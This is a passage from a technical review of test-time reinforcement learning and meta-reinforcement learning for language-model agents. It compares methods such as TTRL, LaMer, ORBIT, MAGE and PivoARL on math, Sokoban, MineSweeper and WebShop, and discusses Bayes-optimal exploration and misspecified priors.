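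This recipe raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on another competition, HMMT 2025. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its longest training limit, and overtook some much larger models on AIME. It did less well when it was made to continue by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The share of AIME problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, from 65.2% to 67.2%. Setlur and colleagues take this as evidence that training did more than sharpen existing skills. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to less than one problem.

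The evidence that the model learned within a response is better in Countdown. As training went on, each guess depended more on the guesses before it, and the model became less likely to repeat the guess it had just made. One long response increasingly beat several short, independent responses with the same total number of checked guesses. This resembles an adaptation gain, but it occurs within a single attempt, and the model's own checks are the only feedback. Learning this way would be harder in Sokoban, because a model that misreads the board will also misjudge its plans.

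### Updating the weights during testing

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but test questions usually come without answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement among the model's own answers as a substitute. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a test question.
2. The most common answer becomes the provisional correct answer.
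3. Every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the answers.
5. The process repeats many times across the test questions, with new answers and new votes from the updated model.

On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. The gains were smaller on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) give scores by level for the same model, apparently after training on all five levels together. They also tested a version in which a language model writes code to check each answer, and answers that pass get more weight in the vote.

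| Level | Before training | Trained on that level only | Trained on all levels | All levels, with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

Before training, the model did worse on level 1, the easiest, than on level 3, so difficulty can't have been the main reason it failed level-1 questions. Its level-1 answers averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training on that level cut that average to 624. Much of the gain from training may come from learning to finish an answer properly.

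The model also did better on level 5 after training on all levels than after training on level 5 alone. Practice on easier questions may have helped with harder ones, though the larger set probably also gave the model more updates. Either way, the model trained on many test questions at once, so its gain on one question may come from practice on the others. To measure adaptation to a single question, an experimenter would have to restore the original weights before training on the next.

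### When the majority is wrong

A vote can point the model towards the right answer only if that answer is the most common one. Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority does less harm than it seems. On AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of individual answers received the correct reward. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the wrong majority and correctly earned 0. But this figure makes the method look safer than it is, because only wrong answers earn a reward when the majority is wrong.

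Liao and colleagues found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Code checks therefore helped more at the higher difficulty levels, though by only two points at level 5. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a new sample of answers may produce a different winner.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training, using three models and two sets of questions. The models could already reliably solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mostly made them more consistent on those. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse on 21.6%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though it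 got worse on 53.8% of the problems. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

The damage came from votes that settled on a wrong answer. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama got wrong more often after training or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage by giving unstable votes less weight, keeping a small reward for common minority answers and skipping many updates once a contested vote had settled. With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6% under ordinary test-time training. The method worked best on problems that the model initially solved 30% to 70% of the time. On problems the model almost never solved, there were too few correct answers to protect.

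### Learning before the first success

Some tasks offer a better reward than a vote, such as whether code passes the tests that come with a programming question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that test-time reinforcement learning is most reliable when the reward tracks correctness. But with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing until its first success, and by then it has already solved the question.

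*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model on feedback such as runtime errors, so it can learn even if every attempt so far has failed. After the model attempts a question, a second copy of it is given the feedback and rates each word of the attempt. Training then moves the first copy towards those ratings, which transfers information from the context into the weights.

The experiment compared weight updates with independent retries and with memory of past feedback, using Qwen3-8B. On nine very hard programming questions, the model found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 41.5% of cases with independent retries, 35.6% with memory and 53.2% with weight updates. The adaptation gain over independent retries was about −6 points for memory and +12 for weight updates. The ranking was the same on 19 hard questions, with 72.3% for independent retries, 68.4% for memory and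 78% for weight updates. Memory may have done worse than independent retries because the context filled up after roughly 1,000 attempts on the very hard questions, and the harness then dropped the oldest feedback. The sample is small, and much of the advantage of weight updates on the very hard questions may come from one question that only they solved.

A score that rises with the quality of a solution also gives the model something to learn from early on. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time, such as making a piece of code for a graphics chip run faster. Each run made 25,600 attempts in 50 rounds and cost around 500 dollars. Because only the best solution mattered, they replaced the average reward with the objective

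$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the best attempts count. On one chip, the H100, the resulting code ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model.

Weight updates may not account for all of that difference. The method also starts new attempts from good earlier solutions, which is a form of memory. On one mathematics problem, a method that reused earlier solutions without training did slightly worse than independent attempts, but many of its attempts ran out of context before they finished.

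Sokoban shows whether the agent has solved the board, so it doesn't need a vote. Counting the boxes on targets would give partial credit on boards the agent never solves, but it would also reward pushing a box onto a target where it blocks the other boxes.

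## Training agents to learn from failed attempts

Updating the weights separately for each hard board takes a lot of compute. LaMer, the meta-RL method of Jiang and colleagues, instead trains the agent in advance to learn from failure, so that it can later adapt with its weights fixed.

### How a failed attempt earns credit

When LaMer's agent fails a training board, it writes a reflection that ends with a new plan, then tries again with the record of its moves and the reflection in its prompt. It runs eight trials on each board, with up to three attempts per trial.

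Within attempt $n$, the return of the action at step $t$ is the usual discounted sum of the rewards from that step on:

$$g_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma_{\text{step}}\, r_{n,t+1} + \gamma_{\text{step}}^2\, r_{n,t+2} + \cdots$$

LaMer adds the returns of the later attempts in the same trial:

$$G_{n,t} = g_{n,t} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, g_{n+1,1} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\, g_{n+2,1} + \cdots$$

Here $g_{n+1,1}$ is the return of the next attempt from its first step, and the sum stops at the last attempt of the trial. The cross-attempt discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6 by default.

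Suppose the agent fails its first attempt and succeeds on its second, earning a reward of 10. Ignoring the per-step discount, every action in the second attempt has a return of 10, and every action in the first has a return of 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the agent succeeds only on the third attempt, the returns for the three attempts are 3.6, 6 and 10. With a step discount of 0.95 and a second attempt of eight moves, the return of 6 in the first example falls to about 4.2. LaMer also trains each reflection using the reward from the attempt that follows it.

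In ordinary reinforcement learning, the attempts are independent and a failed one always scores zero. Suppose all eight first attempts at a board fail, but two of them lead to success on the second attempt and the other six trials never succeed. With ordinary training, the agent would learn nothing from these first attempts, because their rewards are identical. Under LaMer, their returns are 6, 6 and six zeros, with an average of 1.5. If the algorithm compares first attempts with each other, the two that led to success score 4.5 above the average, so training makes them more likely.

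Every action in the failed attempt gets the same extra credit. In MineSweeper, a pointless click gets the same credit of 6 as the click that revealed a helpful number. The later success may also have been luck. Training has to average over many trials to separate the useful actions from the rest.

### Results at the training level

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with several ordinary algorithms, of which GiGPO did best. The table shows the percentage of WebShop requests and new boards that each agent solved. The boards had two boxes or three mines, as in training.

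| Environment | Agent | Within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO, independent attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer, linked attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO, independent attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer, linked attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO, independent attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
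| WebShop | LaMer, linked attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads by about 12 points in Sokoban, 19 in MineSweeper and 14 in WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The lead comes from recovering more often after a failure. Of the instances LaMer failed at first, it solved 17% on the second attempt in Sokoban, 40% in MineSweeper and 52% in WebShop, compared with between 3% and 6% for GiGPO.

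LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop, and its objective makes that a reasonable trade. If $P_k$ is the share of instances solved within $k$ attempts, the average return, leaving out the step discount, is

$$10\left[P_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}(P_2 - P_1) + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2(P_3 - P_2)\right].$$

With a cross-attempt discount of 0.6, LaMer's discounted return on MineSweeper is 6.0 and GiGPO's is 5.4. LaMer's return is higher at any discount above about 0.36. Below that, its later successes no longer outweigh its weaker first attempt.

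GiGPO had no memory in this comparison. Adding LaMer's memory raised its score by a few points in Sokoban and MineSweeper, as described earlier, and lowered it by about one point in WebShop. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points on the three tasks, so memory explains only part of its advantage. Prompting the untrained model to reflect barely helped. With Reflexion, in which a frozen model writes notes after each failure, the model solved 12.1% of Sokoban boards within three attempts, compared with 12.9% without notes.

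Even so, we can't calculate LaMer's adaptation gain from these results, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how many instances LaMer solves in three independent attempts. Some of the rise in success after the first attempt may come from LaMer trying different things, regardless of what its notes contain.

With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of LaMer's 14-point lead over GiGPO after three attempts at Sokoban was already there on the first attempt, before the agent had written any reflection. LaMer solved 17.6% of boards on the first attempt and 20.3% within three, while GiGPO went from 5.9% to 6.3%. In MineSweeper, most of the lead came from the later attempts, as LaMer rose from 47.7% to 65.6% and GiGPO only from 39.1% to 42.2%.

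### Variety, discount and memory

Jiang and colleagues turn their groups of identical attempts into a single measure of variety. If a share $p_i$ of the attempts at an instance falls into group $i$, the variety is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of ten attempts ranges from 0 if they are identical to about 2.3 if they are all different. In Sokoban, MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer kept more of the untrained model's variety than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Variety alone isn't enough, since the untrained model rarely succeeded. Entropy also doesn't show whether an agent changes its plan for a good reason.

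Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with cross-attempt discounts from 0.3 to 0.9. A value of 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, while 0.9 worked better in MineSweeper. They suggest that agents benefit from more deliberate exploration in MineSweeper. The game's hidden mines can explain this only in part, because WebShop also hides information.

In another experiment, they changed what the memory held during training and testing. The table gives the percentage of instances solved within three attempts.

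| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best in every environment, though in Sokoban their lead over the default was negligible. Jiang and colleagues think that a short note gives the agent more focused guidance than a long record. In Sokoban, the agent with records alone did worse than GiGPO without memory, so more information about past attempts can hurt performance.

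Reflections can accompany better results even when their reasoning is wrong. In a MineSweeper example from Jiang and colleagues, the agent recommends opening the cell in row 6, column 2 because no opened cell is next to it, but then notes that the cell directly above shows a 2, so that neighbor is already open. The paper doesn't test the agent with reflections from another board.

For each instance, LaMer ran eight trials of up to three attempts and ordinary training ran 24 independent attempts, so the two methods used similar amounts of data. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because each attempt has to wait for the one before it, while independent attempts can run in parallel. The version submitted for review put the slowdown at two to three times. The comparison holds the number of attempts equal, but not the training time or the amount of text the model processes.

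### Counting successes across games

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, from February 2026, introduced a method called ORBIT with a simpler objective. The agent makes three attempts at an instance with the full record of earlier ones in its context, and the reward for the whole trial is the number of successes:

$$R = s_1 + s_2 + s_3,$$

where $s_n$ is 1 if attempt $n$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. There is no discount between attempts. GRPO compares four whole trials and gives every action in a trial the same advantage, so the algorithm doesn't try to work out which attempt deserved the credit. An agent that finds a solution early can earn more by repeating it.

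The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test used two games that the agent had never practised:

- In Maze, the agent has nine moves to reach a goal and sees only the four cells around it.
- In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it learns how many digits are right and how many are in the right place.

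The maze and the Mastermind code stay the same throughout a trial. There are 120 possible codes, and an agent that remembers its first two attempts can start the third with feedback on six guesses.

On the third attempt, Qwen3-8B trained with ORBIT solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games and 22% before training. In Mastermind, the third-attempt success rates were 59% with ORBIT, 21% with ordinary training and 27% before training. These rates include instances the agent had already solved and only needed to repeat. The Mastermind result is strong evidence that training on linked attempts teaches something that single-attempt training doesn't, since ordinary training left the model slightly worse than the untrained one.

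The evidence for better exploration is weaker. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* counts how many new states an agent visits after it fails.

| Training | New states on attempt 2, after one failure | New states on attempt 3, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

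ORBIT visits the most new states, but ordinary training accounts for about four-fifths of the increase on the second attempt. Each agent's average also covers different instances, because each agent fails on different ones. ORBIT fails less often, so the instances in its average may be harder.

Larger models benefited more. When the experimenters trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, success on the third attempt rose the most with model size, while the 14B model's success on the first attempt could fall. They suggest that larger models use the early attempts to gather information. However, they compared the checkpoints that did best on the third attempt, which probably makes the gains on later attempts look somewhat larger than they are.

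Search agents face a further difficulty because they aren't told after an attempt whether their answer was right. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* rewards every answer in a trial during training, without discounting later ones, and relies on reflection alone at test time. An optional setting gives chosen early attempts no reward of their own, so they only inform later answers. This setting helped on ASearcher, which requires longer searches.

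### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward the change in score from one attempt to the next. If $R(\tau_n)$ is the score of attempt $n$, its reward is

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0.$$

Over three attempts, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$R(\tau_1) + \left[R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\right] + \left[R(\tau_3) - R(\tau_2)\right] = R(\tau_3).$$

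The total is the score of the last attempt. Without a discount, the agent neither gains nor loses by failing on purpose at first and improving later, and the early attempts matter only for what they teach it.

In training, though, Yang and colleagues used the same cross-attempt discount as LaMer, 0.6, and then the scores no longer cancel completely. If the discount applies to each improvement in turn, the total becomes

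$$0.4\,R(\tau_1) + 0.24\,R(\tau_2) + 0.36\,R(\tau_3).$$

The next table gives the value of a trial under each objective, with 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. LaMer ends a trial at the first success, so the trial's value depends only on when that success comes.

| Three attempts | LaMer | MAGE, no discount | MAGE, discount 0.6 | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
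| Fail, succeed, succeed | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Succeed, succeed, succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Succeed, succeed, fail | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 2 |

With the discount, MAGE's objective differs from LaMer's only when the agent fails after an earlier success. The published formula for the return adds each later attempt's full return, which already includes the attempts after it. Taken literally, the formula counts the third attempt's improvement twice and gives the three scores weights of 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. This may be a notation error.

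Yang and colleagues also trained agents to play Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The agent plays the same opponent for a whole trial without being told the opponent's strategy, so it can use the early games to find weaknesses. They trained the agents against several kinds of opponent and normalised the advantages separately for each, because an easy opponent would otherwise distort the scores against a hard one. The table gives success on the final attempt, in percent.

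| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100 |

MAGE's agent often scored lower on its first attempt than on later ones. Between the first and fifth attempts, its score rose from 40.6% to 77.3% in Sokoban and from 66.4% to 100% in WebShop.

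### Why the comparisons disagree

LaMer trails GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop in these results, although Jiang and colleagues found it well ahead on both. The code page for *MAGE* lists LaMer's code among the projects it builds on, so a faulty reimplementation is not the obvious explanation. But the experiments differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, which writes a longer chain of reasoning before each action, while Jiang and colleagues turned this mode off. Yang and colleagues also allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens in Sokoban, four times the limit Jiang and colleagues used. Without training, their prompted model solved 38.3% of the Sokoban boards, while the one Jiang and colleagues used solved about 12% within three attempts. A model that already plans and checks its moves during an attempt may gain less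 from reflecting afterwards.

They also sampled training attempts at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0, which could hurt a method that depends on trying different things.

The reward for failure also changed, from 0 to −10, along with small penalties for invalid actions and long responses. If a trial still ends at the first success, LaMer's return is now 10 for solving a board on the first attempt, −4 on the second, −12.4 on the third and −19.6 for never solving it. On a scale from the worst outcome (0%) to the best (100%), a second-attempt success is now worth 53%, down from 60% under the old reward, and a third-attempt success 24%, down from 36%. The new reward therefore weakens LaMer's incentive to use later attempts. It doesn't change these proportions for MAGE, whose reward depends only on differences between scores.

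This may help to explain why two WebShop experiments had such different results. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent with a LaMer-style sum of scores and kept their other settings, its success rose by only about 0.8 points over the attempts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, LaMer's success rose by 21 points. The two objectives are written so similarly that the choice between them seems unlikely to account for the gap by itself.

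The scores may also measure different things. Jiang and colleagues count an instance as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds. Yang and colleagues label their table as success on the final attempt, but elsewhere they define their measure as success at least once within $k$ attempts. They also describe the ALFWorld score as success within ten. Their percentages are consistent with tests of 128 instances. If that is the number, LaMer's deficit in Sokoban is four boards and could easily be chance. Its deficit in WebShop would be twelve requests, which is less likely to be chance.

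Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a third comparison in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, using settings closer to LaMer's. They used the same model without its thinking mode, the same response limit and the same discount. The table shows LaMer's lead over GiGPO in percentage points, based on each paper's main scores.

| Environment | Jiang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
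|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | +11.8 | −3.1 | no result |
| MineSweeper | +19.3 | no result | +13.1 |
| WebShop | +13.9 | −9.4 | −7.4 |
| ALFWorld | no overall score | +1.5 | −3.1 |
| SciWorld | no result | no result | +8.6 |

LaMer's lead in MineSweeper is the best supported, since two groups found it. In WebShop, LaMer trails in two of three comparisons. Thinking mode can't be the only reason the WebShop results differ, because Guo and colleagues also turned it off. GiGPO rose from 67.9% on the first WebShop attempt to 82.6% within three attempts in their experiment, but gained less than two points in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. LaMer's advantage seems to depend partly on how repetitive the ordinary agent becomes in training, which can vary between runs.

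In each paper, the group's own method outperformed the others on most measures. Researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so a comparison by a group with no method of its own would be more convincing. That comparison would also need several training runs per method to show how much the results vary by chance.

### Which part of a failed attempt deserves credit

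Guo and colleagues argue that credit from later attempts can reward the mistake that caused a failure. Their method, PivoARL, has the agent identify its earliest mistake, then restarts from the state just before it. In the failed attempt, only the actions before the mistake share in the credit for a later success. If an agent makes four good clicks in MineSweeper, hits a mine on the fifth and then succeeds after restarting from just before the fifth click, the first four clicks get discounted credit and the fifth gets none.

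PivoARL solved 78.1% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 61.5% for LaMer. When Guo and colleagues kept the restarts but also gave credit to mistakes, success fell to 54.6%. This supports their argument against crediting mistakes, at least when attempts resume partway through. The case is less clear with full restarts, because a click that hits a mine also shows the agent where the mine is.

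The method depends on the agent finding its own mistake and on an environment that can return to an earlier state. A MineSweeper game can go back to the turn before the agent hit a mine, and a simulated shop can reverse a purchase, but a real shop may not accept a return.

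## What meta-reinforcement learning research says about adapting outside the training range

LaMer and ORBIT apply meta-reinforcement learning to language models. Researchers first developed the approach with much smaller neural networks, usually trained from scratch and without language. That earlier work helps explain why an agent that learned to explore on easier instances may explore the wrong places on harder ones, or stop exploring too soon.

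### The best learner for one set of tasks

In this literature, a "task" is whatever stays fixed during a trial, which can be as specific as one MineSweeper board. The agent doesn't know which task it has drawn, and training rewards it for doing well on average over all of them. By that standard, the best possible agent starts each trial with a prior, which gives each task a probability equal to its frequency in training. After every observation, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

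$$b_{t+1}(m) \propto b_t(m)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid m, a_t).$$

Here $b_t(m)$ is the agent's belief at step $t$ that it is in task $m$, and $P(o_{t+1} \mid m, a_t)$ is the probability that task $m$ would produce the latest observation after action $a_t$. If a task could not have produced that observation, the agent's belief in that task drops to zero.

The Bayes-adaptive view treats this belief as part of the state of the game, along with facts such as the agent's position. An action can then be valuable because it brings a reward now or because it improves the belief, which leads to more reward later. An agent that maximises the expected total reward is Bayes-optimal. Beck and colleagues explain that such an agent gathers information only when doing so raises later reward, and that it explores more when it has more time left to benefit. In one of their examples, a robot must find a stove along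 a curved kitchen counter. The Bayes-optimal robot walks along the counter until it reaches the stove. If an attempt ends early, it resumes the search where it left off.

Calculating the Bayes-optimal policy is feasible only for simple problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used such problems to test whether ordinary training finds it. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In the bandit tasks, the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. After training on runs of 20 steps, the networks performed almost identically to Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers could also translate between the networks' internal states and those of the Bayes-optimal agents with little error.

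The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the study supports only the first step of the argument, that meta-RL can produce nearly the best learner for its training tasks. The next step is that this learner's exploration depends on its prior, which may give harder instances little or no probability. For example, an agent trained only on three-mine boards could learn that once it has located three mines, every other cell is safe. This is always true in training, but on a board with five mines, the agent would treat the last two as safe.

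### A key in eight drawers

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. The agent has four attempts, opens one drawer in each and remembers what it found. Training could produce a systematic searcher, which always opens a drawer it hasn't tried, or an agent that has memorised four positions and goes through them in turn. Both find the key in every training trial, after 2.5 attempts on average, so training rewards them equally.

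Both agents now get a cabinet with eight drawers. The table shows how often each finds the key, with and without memory of earlier attempts. Without memory, the systematic agent picks at random from all eight drawers, while the other agent picks at random from the four positions it memorised.

| Agent | Within 4 attempts | Within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic, with memory | 50% | 100% |
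| Systematic, independent attempts | 41% | 66% |
| Memorised positions, with memory | 50% | 50% |
| Memorised positions, independent attempts | 34% | 45% |

With memory, the two agents have the same success rate after four attempts. The agent with memorised positions has the larger adaptation gain, 16 points against 9, because without memory it keeps reopening the same few drawers. After eight attempts, its gain falls to 5 points, while the systematic agent's rises to 34.

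Harder instances may therefore need more attempts. No agent can find a key hidden in one of eight drawers more than half the time in four attempts, so a low score under the old limit doesn't prove a failure to adapt. Extra attempts also help show which procedure the agent learned. LaMer and ORBIT both train with at most three attempts, and a test with only three could fail to show the difference between procedures.

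An agent that has never had a fifth attempt may behave strangely when it gets one. Varying the number of attempts during training would reduce this risk.

### Adapting through memory or through gradients

RL², from 2016, trains a recurrent network with ordinary reinforcement learning but keeps the network's memory between attempts within a trial. The weights stay fixed during the trial, so the agent adapts only through its memory. LaMer does much the same, using text in the context as memory.

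MAML, from 2017, adapts by changing the weights. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few policy-gradient steps will produce a good agent for any training task. With one step, the weights for task $i$ are

$$\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta),$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return on that task and $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to raise the return after the update, $J_i(\phi_i)$, across the training tasks.

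Beck and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two approaches. A memory-based robot can learn from one touch that a stove is hot, while a gradient-based robot may need to touch it several times. But if neither robot saw a stove in training, the memory-based one is unlikely to learn to use it. The gradient-based robot could still learn, given enough data, because its update rule works to increase reward on any task.

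This can be slow. In the drawer example, suppose a gradient-based agent opens each of the four familiar drawers with probability 24% and each of the others with probability 1%. If the key is in an unfamiliar drawer and every failure earns a reward of 0, the plain policy gradient is zero until the agent finds the key by chance. The agent would need about 69 attempts to have a 50% chance of finding it. Subtracting a baseline from the reward would help, because each failure would then make the agent less likely to open the same drawer again.

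Gradient-based adaptation also has only weak guarantees. It tends towards a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one, and a single noisy step can make the agent worse. Some researchers have combined the approaches by training a memory-based agent and then updating its weights with policy gradients during testing.

### The cost of a wrong prior

A slightly wrong prior need not do much harm. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied this for Thompson sampling. At each step, this method draws one possible task at random according to the agent's current belief, then acts as if that task were the real one. If the true prior is $P$ and the agent assumes $P'$, they prove that the expected reward changes by at most

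$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B.$$

Here $H$ is the number of choices in a trial and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst options. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two priors. It is 0 if the priors are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

With ten choices, rewards between 0 and 1, and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. This limit grows with the square of the number of choices because each choice is another chance for the wrong prior to change the agent's behaviour, and one change can affect the rewards of the whole trial.

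The move from four drawers to eight is far larger, with a distance of 0.5. If the agent earns 1 point each time it opens the right drawer, it can earn at most 4 points in four choices, but the formula allows a loss of 16, so it is no help here. In general, the bound is informative only when the distance is below $1/(2H)$, or 0.05 for ten choices.

The memorising agent has a worse problem, because its prior gives the other four drawers a probability of zero. After four empty drawers, it has ruled out every possibility it considered, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. For such cases, the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues allows the agent to hold any belief. A trained network is similarly unconstrained, since training never rewarded any particular behaviour in that situation.

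Even a tiny probability can keep the agent searching. If it had given each of the last four drawers a probability of 0.001, it would consider them equally likely after finding four empty drawers. Researchers call this condition a "grain of truth". It is enough in very long trials, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that it offers little reassurance when an agent has only a few choices. They also prove that the loss can grow with the square of the number of choices when there are many more options than choices.

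Agents in simpler bandit problems have coped well with moderate errors in their priors. In an experiment from *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021), making the agent's initial uncertainty about the prior three times too wide or too narrow had no major effect. In *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update*, Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2021) proved that a prior close enough to the true one performs nearly as well in bandits whose payoffs depend linearly on known features. But they assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) priors, which never rule any value out completely and so are a poor model of an agent that has never considered some of the possibilities it faces.

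### Too few training tasks

An agent's prior can also be wrong because it practised on too few tasks, even if the test tasks are no harder. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, analysed an agent that estimates the distribution of tasks from $n$ examples and then acts optimally for that estimate. They spread a little probability around each example, so that the agent also considers similar tasks. With high probability, the agent's loss compared with the best possible agent is at most a constant times

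$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + d}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values needed to describe a task, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. If $\alpha = 1$ and we ignore the logarithm, halving this bound takes 8 times as many training tasks when one value describes a task, and 4,096 times as many when ten do. Rimon and colleagues also show that the number of ways in which tasks actually vary matters most, and this can be much smaller than the number of values in their description.

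One experiment tested the idea on an agent that had to find a goal hidden on a half-circle. The agent was based on VariBAD, a meta-RL method that learns an explicit belief about the current task. It was trained with 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested on 50 new ones. With 40 training goals, it was nearly optimal. With 20 or 30, adding imagined tasks drawn from the estimated task distribution improved its performance modestly. With 10, it failed to generalise with or without the imagined tasks.

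All the test goals lay on the same half-circle. The imagined tasks mainly filled gaps between the training goals and wouldn't have taught the agent to search the other half. Similarly, generating more two-box Sokoban boards teaches an agent more about two-box boards but little about boards with three.

### Training on a vast range of tasks

A more direct remedy is to widen the range of training tasks. DeepMind researchers tried this in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscapes and games. The agents in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained on tasks that changed in response to their progress. They showed broad ability on held-out tasks, and the small percentage they failed completely were also impossible for people. The researchers also showed that further training, which changes the agents' weights, could quickly improve their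 performance on complex tasks outside the training distribution.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added repeated attempts. Its agent, AdA, trained in an expanded XLand with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come near each other. Some combinations lead to dead ends, so the agent has to experiment, remember the results and start again.

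In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. It kept its memory between attempts, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers tested it on 30 held-out, hand-designed tasks, and it improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as trained human players. They also tested it with numbers of attempts not used in training.

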